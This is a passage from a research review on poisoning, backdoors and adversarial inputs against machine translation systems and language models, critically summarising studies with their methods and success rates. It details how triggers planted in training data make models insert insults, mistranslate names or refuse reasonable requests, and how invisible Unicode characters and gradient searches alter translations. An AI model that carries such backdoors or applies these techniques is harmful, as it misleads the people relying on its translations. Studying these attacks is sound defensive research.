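The researchers compared simple insertion with a refined method that used only sentences whose toxin disappeared in back-translation. Such sentences were scarce (about 2 per cent of the candidates for "flat earth"), so they had a language model write more of them.

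The table gives the attack success rates, along with how often the trigger and the toxin occurred in the clean training text.

| Trigger and toxin | Uses of the trigger | Uses of the toxin | Toxin dropped, simple insertion | Success, simple insertion | Success, refined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, "dopey" | 21 | 1 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| Van Gogh, "madman" | 14 | 6 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
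| cigarette, "wholesome" | 77 | 4 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth, "flat" | 342 | 293 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Simple insertion failed only for "earth". Wang and colleagues attribute this to how common both "earth" and "flat" were, since the planted text had to override many correct examples of each. The reverse system could also learn a German word for "flat" from 195 examples in the parallel corpus. It presumably produced that word in most cases, which made those pairs harmless.

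The share of dropped toxins alone can't explain the difference, since it was higher for "flat" than for "wholesome". The rarity of the other toxins probably matters too. "Dopey" never occurred in the parallel corpus, so the reverse system had no examples from which to learn its German equivalent. When it didn't drop the word, it may have produced something unrelated, and a pair like that could do nearly as much harm as an omission. The test counted only clear omissions, so it would have missed these cases.

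The refined method raised success for "earth" to 40.1 per cent but didn't help with the other three. For Einstein it did noticeably worse than simple insertion. Wang and colleagues describe the two methods as similar in most cases and don't explain this drop. Perhaps sentences built from a few fragments are too alike for the system to generalise well to other contexts.

Planted sentences were far less efficient than planted pairs. Wang and colleagues' simple insertion of 64 sentences succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time for every phrase, whereas Xu and colleagues reached at least 65 per cent with 32 pairs in a corpus of talks. Xu and colleagues' trigger had no competing clean instances, which explains part of the gap. However, Wang and colleagues used a looser rule for success, requiring only that the toxin appear in the output.

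That looser rule matters little for "dopey", which is unlikely to appear by accident in a translation from Wikipedia, but it is more of a problem for "flat". A few of the test sentences may have been about something flat, so even the 2.6 per cent may overstate what simple insertion achieved. The rule also counts an output as a success even if the toxin is in the wrong place or the rest of the sentence is nonsense.

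### Results with five million pairs

The larger system was trained on 5 million sentence pairs and another 5 million back-translated news sentences. Wang and colleagues tested only the Einstein phrase on it. With 1,024 planted sentences, simple insertion succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time.

The planted sentences outnumbered the clean mentions of Einstein in this training text, of which there were 724. If every planted sentence had become a poison instance, the results of Xu and colleagues would suggest a high success rate. The reverse system was trained on much more text than in the small setting, including five uses of "dopey" in the parallel corpus, and it probably translated the word more reliably.

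The refined method had some success with 256 or more planted sentences, and Wang and colleagues call it highly effective at this scale. With 1,024, it still worked 43 per cent of the time after they gave the trusted sentence pairs eight times their usual weight as a defence. Their figure of 0.02 per cent for 1,024 planted sentences is a share of 5 million sentences. The share of all 10 million training examples is about 0.01 per cent.

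An attacker usually can't run the developer's reverse system to see which words it drops. Wang and colleagues therefore chose the planted sentences with other reverse systems and tested them on the same victim. The attack was less effective with a weak reverse system trained on the small set of talks, but Google Translate worked almost as well as the victim's own reverse system. The Google Translate result would be expected if many systems drop the same unpredictable words, and it makes the attack feasible without access to the victim's internals. But the evidence covers only one phrase, one language pair and Google Translate as it was in 2021.

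The researchers added all these planted sentences directly to the training text. The clean text came from news sites, where an outsider can't normally publish. Wang and colleagues point instead to general web collections, which include blogs and other user-generated pages, but they didn't test whether a sentence planted on such a page would reach a finished corpus.

### Memorised phrases

To see what the system had learned, Wang and colleagues looked at its attention weights for one German sentence, about Einstein visiting a laboratory in 1923. These weights show how much the network draws on each source word as it produces each piece of the translation.

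With 64 planted sentences in the small setting, the system drew mainly on the German "Albert Einstein" while writing "dopey Albert Einstein", because it had learned to treat the insult as part of the name's translation. With 1,024 planted sentences, the system drew on the name only for the first piece of the phrase. For the rest, the weights fell on punctuation or the end-of-sentence marker, which carry no meaning to translate.

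Wang and colleagues interpret the second pattern as memorisation, meaning that once the system has begun the phrase, it completes it from the words it has already written, without using the German. This would also explain why, in other tests, simple insertion worked better with the toxin after the name than before it. The system writes from left to right, so a toxin after the name always follows the same words. However, one sentence is weak evidence, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what causes a network's output.

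### A simulated low-resource language

The small setting imitates a low-resource language by using only a little German. The attack might work better or worse on a real one. A poor reverse system would drop more toxins, but it would also lose or garble more names, and the system can't learn anything about the German name from a pair that lacks it. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) later used a real low-resource pair, Malay and Javanese, but planted sentence pairs rather than text in one language.

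The attack as tested can only add words, because it relies on the reverse system dropping a word. For the attack to replace one town with another, the reverse system would have to translate the wrong town's name as the right one.

### How far current systems depend on machine-made pairs

Back-translation remains in use in 2026. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built synthetic pairs for a system covering 1,600 languages, using web pages and PDF files in more than 2,000 languages. By one of their counts, about 230 million sentences remained after filtering. Adding such pairs raised quality for every group of languages they tested. Much of this text is in small languages, so planting text there would mainly affect translation into them.

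Analysts who read English are more exposed through English text that a developer translates into the foreign language. *DIETA* (2026), which describes an Italian–English system, reports back-translating about 76 million English news sentences and 100 million English sentences from the general web. The web sentences matter more here because anyone can publish on the web. Both projects produced their synthetic text with dedicated translation models or fairly small language models, so the low omission rates of the best current models offer little reassurance about pairs already in circulation.

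Language models adapted for translation can also be exposed to planted text in one language. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, gave a small language model 1,000 sentence pairs and 40,000 sentences in each language. For translation into Odia and Swahili, back-translation beat further training on the same single-language text by 7.7 to 16.4 points on XCOMET, a learned quality metric, when the test text resembled the training text. They credit a design in which the model always learns to produce the human-written sentence, so its own errors appear only in the input. A word planted in those sentences would therefore become part of the output the model learns to produce.

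Other developers reverse the arrangement. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, translate sentences from a web corpus. The web text is the input and Gemini's translation is the output to learn. A stray insult on a web page would appear in the input, and if Gemini dropped it, TranslateGemma would at worst learn to leave such words out. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submissions used language models, usually by fine-tuning them, but that doesn't show how many relied on back-translated text.

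With this arrangement, the developer has to trust the model that writes the translations. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned language models and had them generate training data from ordinary prompts. With standard attacks, less than 0.1 per cent of the output was poisoned, because very few prompts touched on the poisoned topic. A modified attack spread to the output much more readily.

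These experiments did not test translation, where how often a name appears depends on the chosen source text. Even 0.1 per cent may not be a safe level for a rare name, since Chen and colleagues' surname attack usually worked at 0.02 per cent.

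## Training experiments on multilingual systems and language models

The experiments so far poisoned the training data for one language pair and tested the same pair. But many current systems translate between dozens or hundreds of languages with a single network, and a language model uses one set of parameters for all its languages. An attacker might therefore plant text in a language that few developers can read to change translations from another language that intelligence offices use every day.

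This can happen in a dedicated translation system, though how often depends heavily on how the trigger is spelled. The results for language models conflict, and hardly any of them come from translation.

### Poison in Malay and Javanese

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained one Transformer to translate in all 30 directions between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. More than half of the 98.78 million training sentence pairs were Indonesian–English, and only 0.43 million were Malay–Javanese. The researchers put all the poisoned data in the Malay–Javanese set and looked for its effects on other language pairs, especially in translation from Indonesian into English.

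The researchers ran eight attacks in the same system, on nouns, adjectives, numbers and names. One was meant to turn "Ford" into "Tesla", and another to insert an insult before "Einstein". Apart from two numbers, the toxins were English words, even though the text was supposedly Javanese. They tested each attack on 100 Wikipedia sentences and counted a success whenever the translation contained the toxin.

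They made the poisoned data in three ways. The first was to insert the trigger and the toxin into unrelated sentence pairs. The second was to take pairs that already contained the trigger and replace its translation with the toxin. The third was to put poisoned Indonesian–English pairs into the Malay–Javanese data, where they carried the wrong language labels. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in systems trained from scratch.

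| Translation direction | Training pairs | Inserted words | Replaced words | Mislabelled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 0.43 million | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 0.78 million | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 4.86 million | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Malay to English | 13.44 million | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Indonesian to English | 54.08 million | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

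The abstract gives an average success rate of 20 per cent for high-resource pairs. Only the mislabelled sentences reached that rate, and they were actually Indonesian–English text, so they are poor evidence that poison in one language pair affects another. When the poison was in genuine Malay–Javanese sentences, the rate for Indonesian to English was 13 to 14 per cent. The mislabelled sentences were also the easiest to detect. A filter that discarded the fifth of the data with the lowest language-identification scores removed about half of them, and BLEU for Malay to Javanese fell from 16.0 to 11.2.

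The abstract also says that the poison made up less than 0.01 per cent of the data. That is true of the whole corpus but not of the Malay–Javanese part. The paper gives a total of 1,024 poison instances but does not make clear whether this is for all eight attacks together or for each one. If it covers all eight, the poison was 0.001 per cent of the corpus and 0.24 per cent of the Malay–Javanese pairs. If each attack had 1,024, the shares were 0.008 and 1.9 per cent.

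An average success rate of 13 per cent over eight attacks might mean that one attack nearly always worked and the others failed. The results also include no success rate for an unpoisoned system, and some of the successes may be accidental. For example, one attack was meant to turn "old" into "new", a word that appears in many correct translations.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted 4,096 poison instances and averaged the results of ten attacks for each of seven types of trigger and toxin. The success rate in Indonesian-to-English translation ranged from 0.3 per cent, for additions to a number, to 32.0 per cent, for nouns spelled differently in Indonesian and Malay. The rate was 19.3 per cent for nouns spelled the same in both languages. The researchers attribute this lower rate to shared words having more clean instances across the corpus. They also expect names to be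 harder to attack, because names are usually written identically in languages with the same alphabet and the system learns to copy them.

Competition from clean instances doesn't explain the results for the nonsense words they also tried, which had practically no clean instances. The attack on these words worked 90.9 per cent of the time in Malay to Javanese but only 10.2 per cent of the time in Indonesian to English, so something else must limit how far the poison spreads. Adding more poison raised success in translation into Javanese but made little difference in other directions.

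### Shared spelling and shared meaning

A multilingual system splits text into pieces from a single vocabulary, which in this case had 256,000 entries. When Malay and Indonesian use the same word, they use the same pieces, and the network stores what it learns about those pieces in the same parameters. Wang and colleagues describe the choice of a translated word as a probability

p(t | s, c, l)

where t is the word in the translation, s the source word, c its context and l the language tag. Normally c and l help the system to separate languages that share a spelling. The researchers suggest that enough poison makes s dominate, so that the system produces the toxin whenever it meets the trigger, whatever the language.

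The attack probably spread to English more easily because the toxins were English words. A system that has learned to write an English word in a Javanese sentence should be even more likely to write it in an English one. A Javanese toxin might have spread to English much less, but the researchers didn't test that.

A separate experiment tested a change of script by planting poison in the Tamil–Javanese data, with triggers in Tamil script. The attacks succeeded almost 90 per cent of the time in Tamil to Javanese and about 62 per cent of the time in Tamil to English and Tamil to Indonesian. They never succeeded in English to Indonesian, where the same names and words appear in Latin letters, because they depended on the trigger's spelling rather than its meaning.

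For an office that reads English translations, the 62 per cent rate is more worrying than the 20 per cent in the paper's abstract. Poison in one small collection, which the office would never use, changed most of the Tamil-to-English test translations that contained the trigger. The researchers attribute the high rate to how rarely the Tamil words occurred in the corpus. A foreign name can appear in far fewer clean examples in its own script than in Latin letters, which many languages share.

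These systems had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a separate decoder, which writes the translation. The researchers did not test chatbot-style language models, which have only a decoder, because such models then translated worse, especially for low-resource languages, and were expensive to train. Translation quality is now a much weaker reason to exclude them, since most of the systems in the 2025 WMT competition used language models.

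### Why low-resource languages are exposed

Few people can check sentences in a low-resource language, and the checking tools are weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that the defences proposed for translation rely on good language models, which rarely exist for these languages. The existing data is also so poor that a strange sentence doesn't stand out. They cite a 2022 audit of web corpora in which Kreutzer and colleagues found that some low-resource collections had no usable text and that about 9 per cent of one large corpus was in the wrong language.

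Developers also tend to train on small languages more often than their share of the data would justify, because otherwise the large languages would swamp them. In the usual method, a language pair with n sentence pairs gets a share of training proportional to

n^(1/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 each pair gets its natural share, and higher values favour the small ones. Wang and colleagues used T = 1.5. By this formula, their system would have seen each Malay–Javanese sentence about five times as often as each Indonesian–English one, so a planted sentence would have counted for more in the small collection.

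Varying the temperature changed attack success markedly in the poisoned pair but hardly at all in Indonesian to English. Extra repetition therefore mainly endangers people who use the small language. The figures for translation into Javanese and from Tamil suggest that poison is also most likely to affect these users.

The researchers acknowledge that Malay–Javanese, with 430,000 sentence pairs, has more data than many languages do, and that they chose it because data for really small languages was hard to get. They also trained on only six languages. In a system with hundreds, the same spelling might appear in more languages, which would bring in more clean instances of a word and more places to plant poison. These results don't show which effect would be stronger.

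### Transfer between languages in language models

A backdoor in a language model that responded to the meaning of a trigger would still work if the trigger were written in a different script. The strongest evidence for this comes from *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes most of the researchers behind the Malay–Javanese experiments. They poisoned instruction tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a language model on example requests and answers.

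They tuned their main model, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. In one language they poisoned 1,000 of the 5,000 examples, or 1.7 per cent of the whole set, by adding a fixed sentence to the request and replacing the answer. They then translated that sentence into the other languages and tested whether it still worked there.

In one version, the researchers tried to make the model answer with a fixed hateful sentence. This worked more than 99 per cent of the time in whichever language they had poisoned, but the effect spread unevenly to other languages. Poison in Chinese worked more than half the time in English and Vietnamese. When they poisoned both Portuguese and Vietnamese, average success over the 12 languages rose to 71.3 per cent. Across all their tests, the effect spread least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The researchers attribute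 this to the absence of these languages from BLOOM's earlier training.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of the strongest commercial models, to refuse reasonable requests. After training on poisoned data in French alone, it refused in 99.5 per cent of tests across 12 languages, and after training on Chinese alone, in 99.7 per cent. However, the fine-tuning data contained no other languages, so it had no ordinary examples in German or Thai to counteract the poison. Another test covered 26 languages but changed only the language of the answer and kept the request in French or Chinese, so it was less demanding than it sounds.

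Rewording the trigger sentence barely weakened the attack on GPT-4o, which still succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. He et al. take this as a sign that the backdoor responds to the sentence's meaning. The model might instead have learned to react to almost any friendly remark at the end of a request, which would make the backdoor easier to notice in ordinary use.

He and colleagues did not test translation as a task. Besides the hateful answer and the refusals, they made models mention a brand name. All three behaviours replace or alter an answer in much the same way in every language. To mistranslate a name, a model must recognise one word, replace it with a particular wrong word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

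Other groups have found weaker transfer. Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, trained three models to label sentences as toxic or harmless in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. Of the 24,000 training sentences, they poisoned 1,000, all in one language, so that the models would label a harmless sentence as toxic if it contained the word "Google".

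Their results cover 30 combinations of a poisoned language and a different test language. On average, the attack succeeded in about 15 per cent of cases in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma. In Aya it succeeded in less than 1 per cent, which is no more than a clean model's error rate. When models were tested in the poisoned language itself, success ranged from 54 to almost 100 per cent.

The averages hide large differences depending on which language was poisoned. In Llama, poison in Portuguese worked 92.8 per cent of the time in German, but poison in German worked only 8.6 per cent of the time in Portuguese. Poison in the other languages almost never affected Hindi in any of the models. In their preprint, *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* (2025), Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the model and on shared internal representations, not on script. However, their main test can't separate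 the effects of shared meaning and shared spelling, because the trigger was the same word in every language. They also didn't test translation, which they list among the tasks for future work.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that includes its own experiments, reports that poisoning did not transfer between English and Chinese. The researchers replaced 200 of 2,000 training examples in one language with poisoned ones, to make the model use certain words in its answers. The attack may have failed because it used fewer poisoned examples than the 1,000 that He and colleagues used. Clumsy wording probably doesn't explain the failure, since the researchers tried both crude poison and natural-sounding text from GPT-5.1.

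Research on how these models work internally gives some reason to expect poisoning to transfer between languages. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a multilingual model processes text in an internal "latent language", which can differ from both the input and output languages. If a name in Arabic and the same name in Russian lead to the same internal state, poisoning tied to that state could affect both.

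Researchers can study how backdoors work inside a model by using models with known backdoors. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless three-word Latin triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used these models and reports that the triggers take over components that already handle language. A backdoor that changes one name might work through other parts of the model, because that is a different task from changing the language of a whole passage.

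Direct evidence on translation is recent. In *OPBACKDOOR*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor in language models that biases translations of product reviews for or against a chosen product.

### The 250-document study

The experiments on transfer used hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples in fairly small datasets. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model during pre-training. Their study has strongly influenced how people judge the risk of poisoned web text.

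The researchers trained 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of training text and number of poisoned documents. Larger models received more text, as they would in normal development, and some models of the two smallest sizes received half or double the usual amount. The amount per model ranged from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

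To measure success they used perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Readable text has a low perplexity and random tokens a very high one. The researchers judged that an increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged output. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

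They also tested a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. To save computation, they started with a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training. Poison made up between 0.1 and 5.0 per cent of the added data, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The result was similar when they used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of unpoisoned examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

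The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean text changed, but it varied with the behaviour and training method. In one of the German tests, some batches contained only poisoned examples, and a strong effect took four such batches of 1,024, or 4,096 examples. Concentrating the poison this way is inefficient, so the behaviour alone doesn't explain the gap between 4,096 and 250. Even so, the 250-document figure can't be assumed to hold for every backdoor.

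The study also leaves open whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive in a finished product. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In a small experiment in an appendix, the backdoors from pre-training did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers don't consider this a realistic test of that training, and they call the evidence from other studies inconclusive.

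### Why gibberish is weaker evidence than a wrong name

Almost any random sequence of tokens raises perplexity, so a gibberish backdoor can succeed with many different outputs. A backdoor that changes a name must make the model write one particular wrong name. The model must also translate the rest of the sentence well, or the reader may become suspicious. Souly and colleagues distinguish a collapse in a model's output from a targeted change, which is why they added the German test. That test is closer to translation because the output has to be proper German, but it doesn't require the model to produce a particular wrong word.

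The artificial trigger also makes the task easier, because it doesn't appear in the clean data and so no clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. Users recognize gibberish as an error at once, but they may not notice a wrong name in a fluent sentence.

Planting a wrong name in a general language model might take more or fewer than 250 examples, and the gibberish test is little help in guessing which. Xu and colleagues needed only 32 planted sentence pairs to succeed most of the time with a phrase that had no clean instances. The poisoned documents in the gibberish test were much longer, at about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained some 420,000 tokens. Counts of documents and sentence pairs aren't comparable, and a general language model learns from many kinds of text besides translations.

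### A fixed count and competing examples

The fixed-count result is consistent with the collision results, in which the attacker needed more poison when there were more clean instances. Every clean instance in the collision experiments contained the trigger, while the clean text in the 250-document experiments did not.

Suppose a corpus has N sentence pairs and a name appears, correctly translated, in a fraction f of them. It then has c = fN clean instances. In the simple model from the beginning, poison makes up half of the name's examples when

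m = fN

where m is the number of poison instances. For a brand-new name, as for the artificial trigger in the 250-document study, f is practically zero, so enlarging the corpus hardly changes the number needed. For an established name, clean instances grow with the corpus, and the attacker has to plant more to keep up.

Real systems are easier to poison than this formula implies. In the large system of Xu and colleagues, the attack worked about half the time with 2,048 poison instances, although clean ones outnumbered them three to one. If a corpus ten times as large had ten times as many clean instances, matching that proportion would take about 20,000 poison instances, or perhaps fewer, since the attack worked better when the absolute numbers were larger. Nobody seems to have tested this at that scale.

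In both studies, the number of poison instances is more informative than their share of the data. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that, to judge how well clean instances protect a name in a multilingual system, a developer would have to count them across all languages that spell the name the same way, with a separate count for each script. A politician's name may appear thousands of times in Latin letters but only a few times in Tamil script.

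## Tests of crafted inputs on finished systems

An attacker who can't get text into a training set may still be able to write or edit a document that someone else will translate. Researchers have crafted such adversarial inputs in four ways. Some used the system's own parameters to search for damaging edits, and some practised on a copy of a commercial service. Others swapped in characters that people can't see or can't tell apart from the originals, or wrote instructions into the text for a language model to follow.

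Most of these experiments had an easier goal than swapping one name for another. In many, an attack counted as successful if a chosen word disappeared from the translation or appeared anywhere in it, so the success rates aren't comparable with those for poisoned training data.

### Searching with the system's own parameters

Anyone who has a network's parameters can calculate how a slight change to each part of the input would change the probability of a given output word. These rates of change make up the gradient. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the parameters, while an attacker uses them to adjust the text instead.

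Letters, unlike numbers, can't change slightly. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, therefore used the gradient only as an estimate. Let J be a number that the attacker wants to raise, and let g_a and g_b be its rates of change for the letters a and b at one position in the sentence. Replacing a with b then changes J by roughly

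g_b − g_a

One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to rank every such replacement in a sentence. The researchers made similar estimates for inserting, deleting and swapping letters. The estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the true changes, which is high enough to pick out promising edits but not to predict the effect of each one.

They gave the search two different goals. To remove a word t from the translation, the attacker looks for the altered sentence x′ that makes

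J(x′, t) = −log p(t | x′)

as large as possible, because J is large when the system is unlikely to write t. To put another word t′ in its place, the attacker makes J(x′, t′) as small as possible.

The test systems translated French, German and Czech into English, processed their input letter by letter, and were trained on only 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs from talks. The attacker could change up to 20 per cent of the letters but could not turn a word into another word in the system's vocabulary. Removing a word from the translation took an average of 1.9 edits in French and German and 1.5 in Czech, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random edits. These averages include only the attempts that removed the word, and do not account for any damage to the rest of the sentence.

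Replacing a word was much harder, even when the replacement was the word the system ranked second. When the replacement was the word ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. The wrong name an attacker wants will often be far down that ranking.

In one published example, a crafted input changed a name. A German sentence says that a woman called Auguste entered a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. When the researchers inserted two letters into "Auguste", her name in the English changed from "Augustine" to "Rutgers" and the rest of the translation stayed the same. However, the system had already got the name, the year (1931) and the place (France) wrong when translating the unaltered sentence. In another example, it called a violin maker a "wizard maker", again with unaltered input. Readers would probably not have relied on translations this poor, and a better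 system might be harder to manipulate.

Newer models also seem to cope better with misspelled text. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) cites work from 2018 that found neural translators sensitive to spelling errors, and work from 2025 that found GPT-3.5 surprisingly resilient to artificial ones. But ordinary errors are a milder test than letters chosen with the gradient, so these findings don't show how newer models would handle misspellings found by a deliberate search.

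Misspellings are easy to spot, and later researchers mostly replaced whole words. Cheng and colleagues took this approach in Seq2Sick, published in 2020, which pushes chosen words into a translation and penalises changes to the source. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, compared it with a method of their own, which looks for the sentence x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

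L_Adv(x′, t) + α L_Sim(x, x′)

The first term is −log of the probability that the system gives to the chosen word t at one position in the translation. The second measures how far the altered sentence has moved from the original x:

L_Sim(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′))

Here n is the number of tokens, and vᵢ and vᵢ′ are the lists of numbers that a separate language model uses to represent the i-th token before and after the change. An unchanged token has a cosine of 1 and adds nothing, and a replacement with a related meaning adds little. α sets how heavily changes count.

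Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker replaces one token in a sentence of twenty, and the cosine similarity between the old and new tokens is 0.4. L_Sim is then 0.6 / 20, or 0.03, which adds 0.3 to the sum when α is 10. If the change raises the probability of the chosen word from 0.01 to 0.6, L_Adv falls from 4.6 to 0.5. The sum therefore falls by 3.8, so the search will keep the change.

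The method shifts every token representation slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, replaces each with the nearest real token, and checks whether the translation now contains the chosen word. If not, it repeats the process. The researchers started with α at 10 and lowered it to 4 and then 1 for sentences on which the attack had not yet worked.

The tests used 1,000 English news sentences for each target language and ran on openly available systems. One attack tried to force the word "war" into the translation. The others tried to force in words that the system had ranked second, tenth or hundredth at some position. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

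| Word to force | French, new method | French, Seq2Sick | German, new method | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| Ranked second | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Ranked tenth | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| Ranked hundredth | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

In the 2018 experiments, success fell sharply for unlikely words, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues' method did slightly better with the hundredth most likely word than with the second. Most of this difference is probably due to how the two studies defined success. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to replace a particular old one while the rest of the translation stayed intact, whereas Sadrizadeh and colleagues accepted the word anywhere in the output. Their search also made heavier edits to force in the unlikely words, and for French the average similarity between the altered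 and original sentences fell from 0.91 to 0.84.

The success rate dropped sharply when the researchers fixed the word's position in advance. Someone who wants to change a minister's name faces the same restriction, because the wrong name must appear where the right one would have been. The 99.3 per cent success rate for "war", which could appear anywhere, is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could change a name.

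Some of the successes were not translation errors. In the example printed in the paper, the method forces the French word "programme" into a sentence about a financial rescue package. The system wrote "plan de sauvetage" for the original input and "programme de sauvetage" for the altered one, which is just as good. The serious change comes at the end of the sentence, where the method replaced "bureaucracy" in the English with a clipped form of "workforce", and the system correctly translated that as the French for labour.

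*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) makes the same objection more generally. If an attacker deletes a word from the source, a translation without that word is correct. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which the attacker must leave the targeted word in place and make its translation disappear by changing only other words. Its white-box method could still do this on two popular systems, so the effect is not just a result of how attacks are scored. However, making a name disappear is still easier than choosing what replaces it.

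### Practising on a copy

All the searches above are white-box, meaning they need the model's parameters, which companies keep secret for their commercial services. To get round this, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained copies of three commercial services and used the copies to search for damaging inputs.

The researchers made the copies by sending about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and training their own models on the German translations. On a news test, each copy came within 0.6 BLEU of the original. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English service, made from about 2.1 million sentences, scored 22.0 against the original's 22.1. They estimated that collecting the English–German data could cost as little as $10.

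They then used gradients much as before. For each position in the sentence, they looked for the token whose vector e′ made

e′ · ∇L

smallest, where ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss at that position. Because this is only an estimate, they tried the 50 best candidates on the copy and kept the one that worked best.

For the main test, the researchers took 200 English sentences whose German translations contained a word with a known opposite, and tried to alter each sentence so that the system would write the opposite instead. They didn't allow the attack to insert an English word that meant the same as the opposite. On the copies of the services, successful attacks changed between 10 and 13 per cent of the tokens. The researchers then sent the altered sentences to the real services.

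| Service | Success on the copy | Share of those that also worked on the service | Success over all 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | about 18% |

The often-quoted 23 per cent for Systran leaves out sentences where the search had already failed on the copy. Multiplying the two rates gives the last column, which is a better guide to an attacker's chances with a given sentence. An attacker with plenty of time could try many wordings and send only one that worked.

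In one example, a person calls for help because of the heat. When the researchers changed "100°F" to "102°F", Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. The edit changes the meaning slightly, but a reader would have no reason to expect that result.

Attacks designed on a faithful copy of Google's system carried over to it about twice as often as attacks designed on an ordinary model trained on public data, which carried over 8.8 per cent of the time.

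Wallace, Stern and Song also looked for a phrase that would make a system drop text. They averaged the gradient over many sentences so that the phrase would work with almost any of them. When they added the phrase to a text and put more text after it, Bing left out both the phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 inputs. One input contained news of a rise in Apple's share price, followed by an announcement that a revolution would begin at 6pm. The German translation included only the news about the share price.

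An omission like this could be harder to notice than a wrong word because the German reads as a complete, sensible sentence. But anyone who looked at the English would have seen a string of unrelated English and German fragments in the middle.

These results date from April 2020, and Google has since changed the technology behind its service. The attacks were on English-to-German translation, but an English-speaking analyst needs translation into English. The researchers copied a Nepali-to-English service but report no attacks on it. They also did not test attacks on names. Opposites such as "sad" and "happy" occur in much the same sentences, so it may be easier to make a system confuse them than to make it replace one politician's name with another's.

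### Characters that people cannot see or tell apart

A computer stores text as numeric codes and draws the shapes separately. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used Unicode, the standard behind most modern text, to attack translation systems and other language software. Unicode had 143,859 characters at the time, some of which look alike. The Latin "x" and a Cyrillic letter, for example, have the same shape but different codes. Other characters have no shape at all, and the researchers hid 1,000 of them in the paper's title.

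The tests used four kinds of change. Two were inserting invisible characters and replacing letters with look-alikes. The third used control characters that display text in an order different from its stored order. The fourth added stray letters along with a control character that erases them from the screen but not from the stored text. In every case, a person sees the ordinary sentence while the translation system receives different text.

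These changes do damage because a familiar name normally matches one or two entries in the system's vocabulary. An invisible character in the middle of the name breaks the match, so the system has to use smaller, unsuitable pieces or a marker for unknown text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applied the method to fact-checking software, found that an automatic search for the most damaging changes often altered names and main verbs, which are also the words an analyst most needs.

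Google Translate kept "paypal" as the company's name when Boucher and colleagues translated it from English into Russian. When they replaced one "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, it produced the Russian word for "father".

The other example is an instruction to send money to an account. The English reader sees the number 1234, but the French translation has 4321. The stored text contains 4321 and a control character that reverses the digits on the screen, so in a sense the system translates correctly. This gives an attacker precise control over a number, because digits in any order still make a number. It presumably gives much less control over a name, since most names become nonsense with their letters rearranged.

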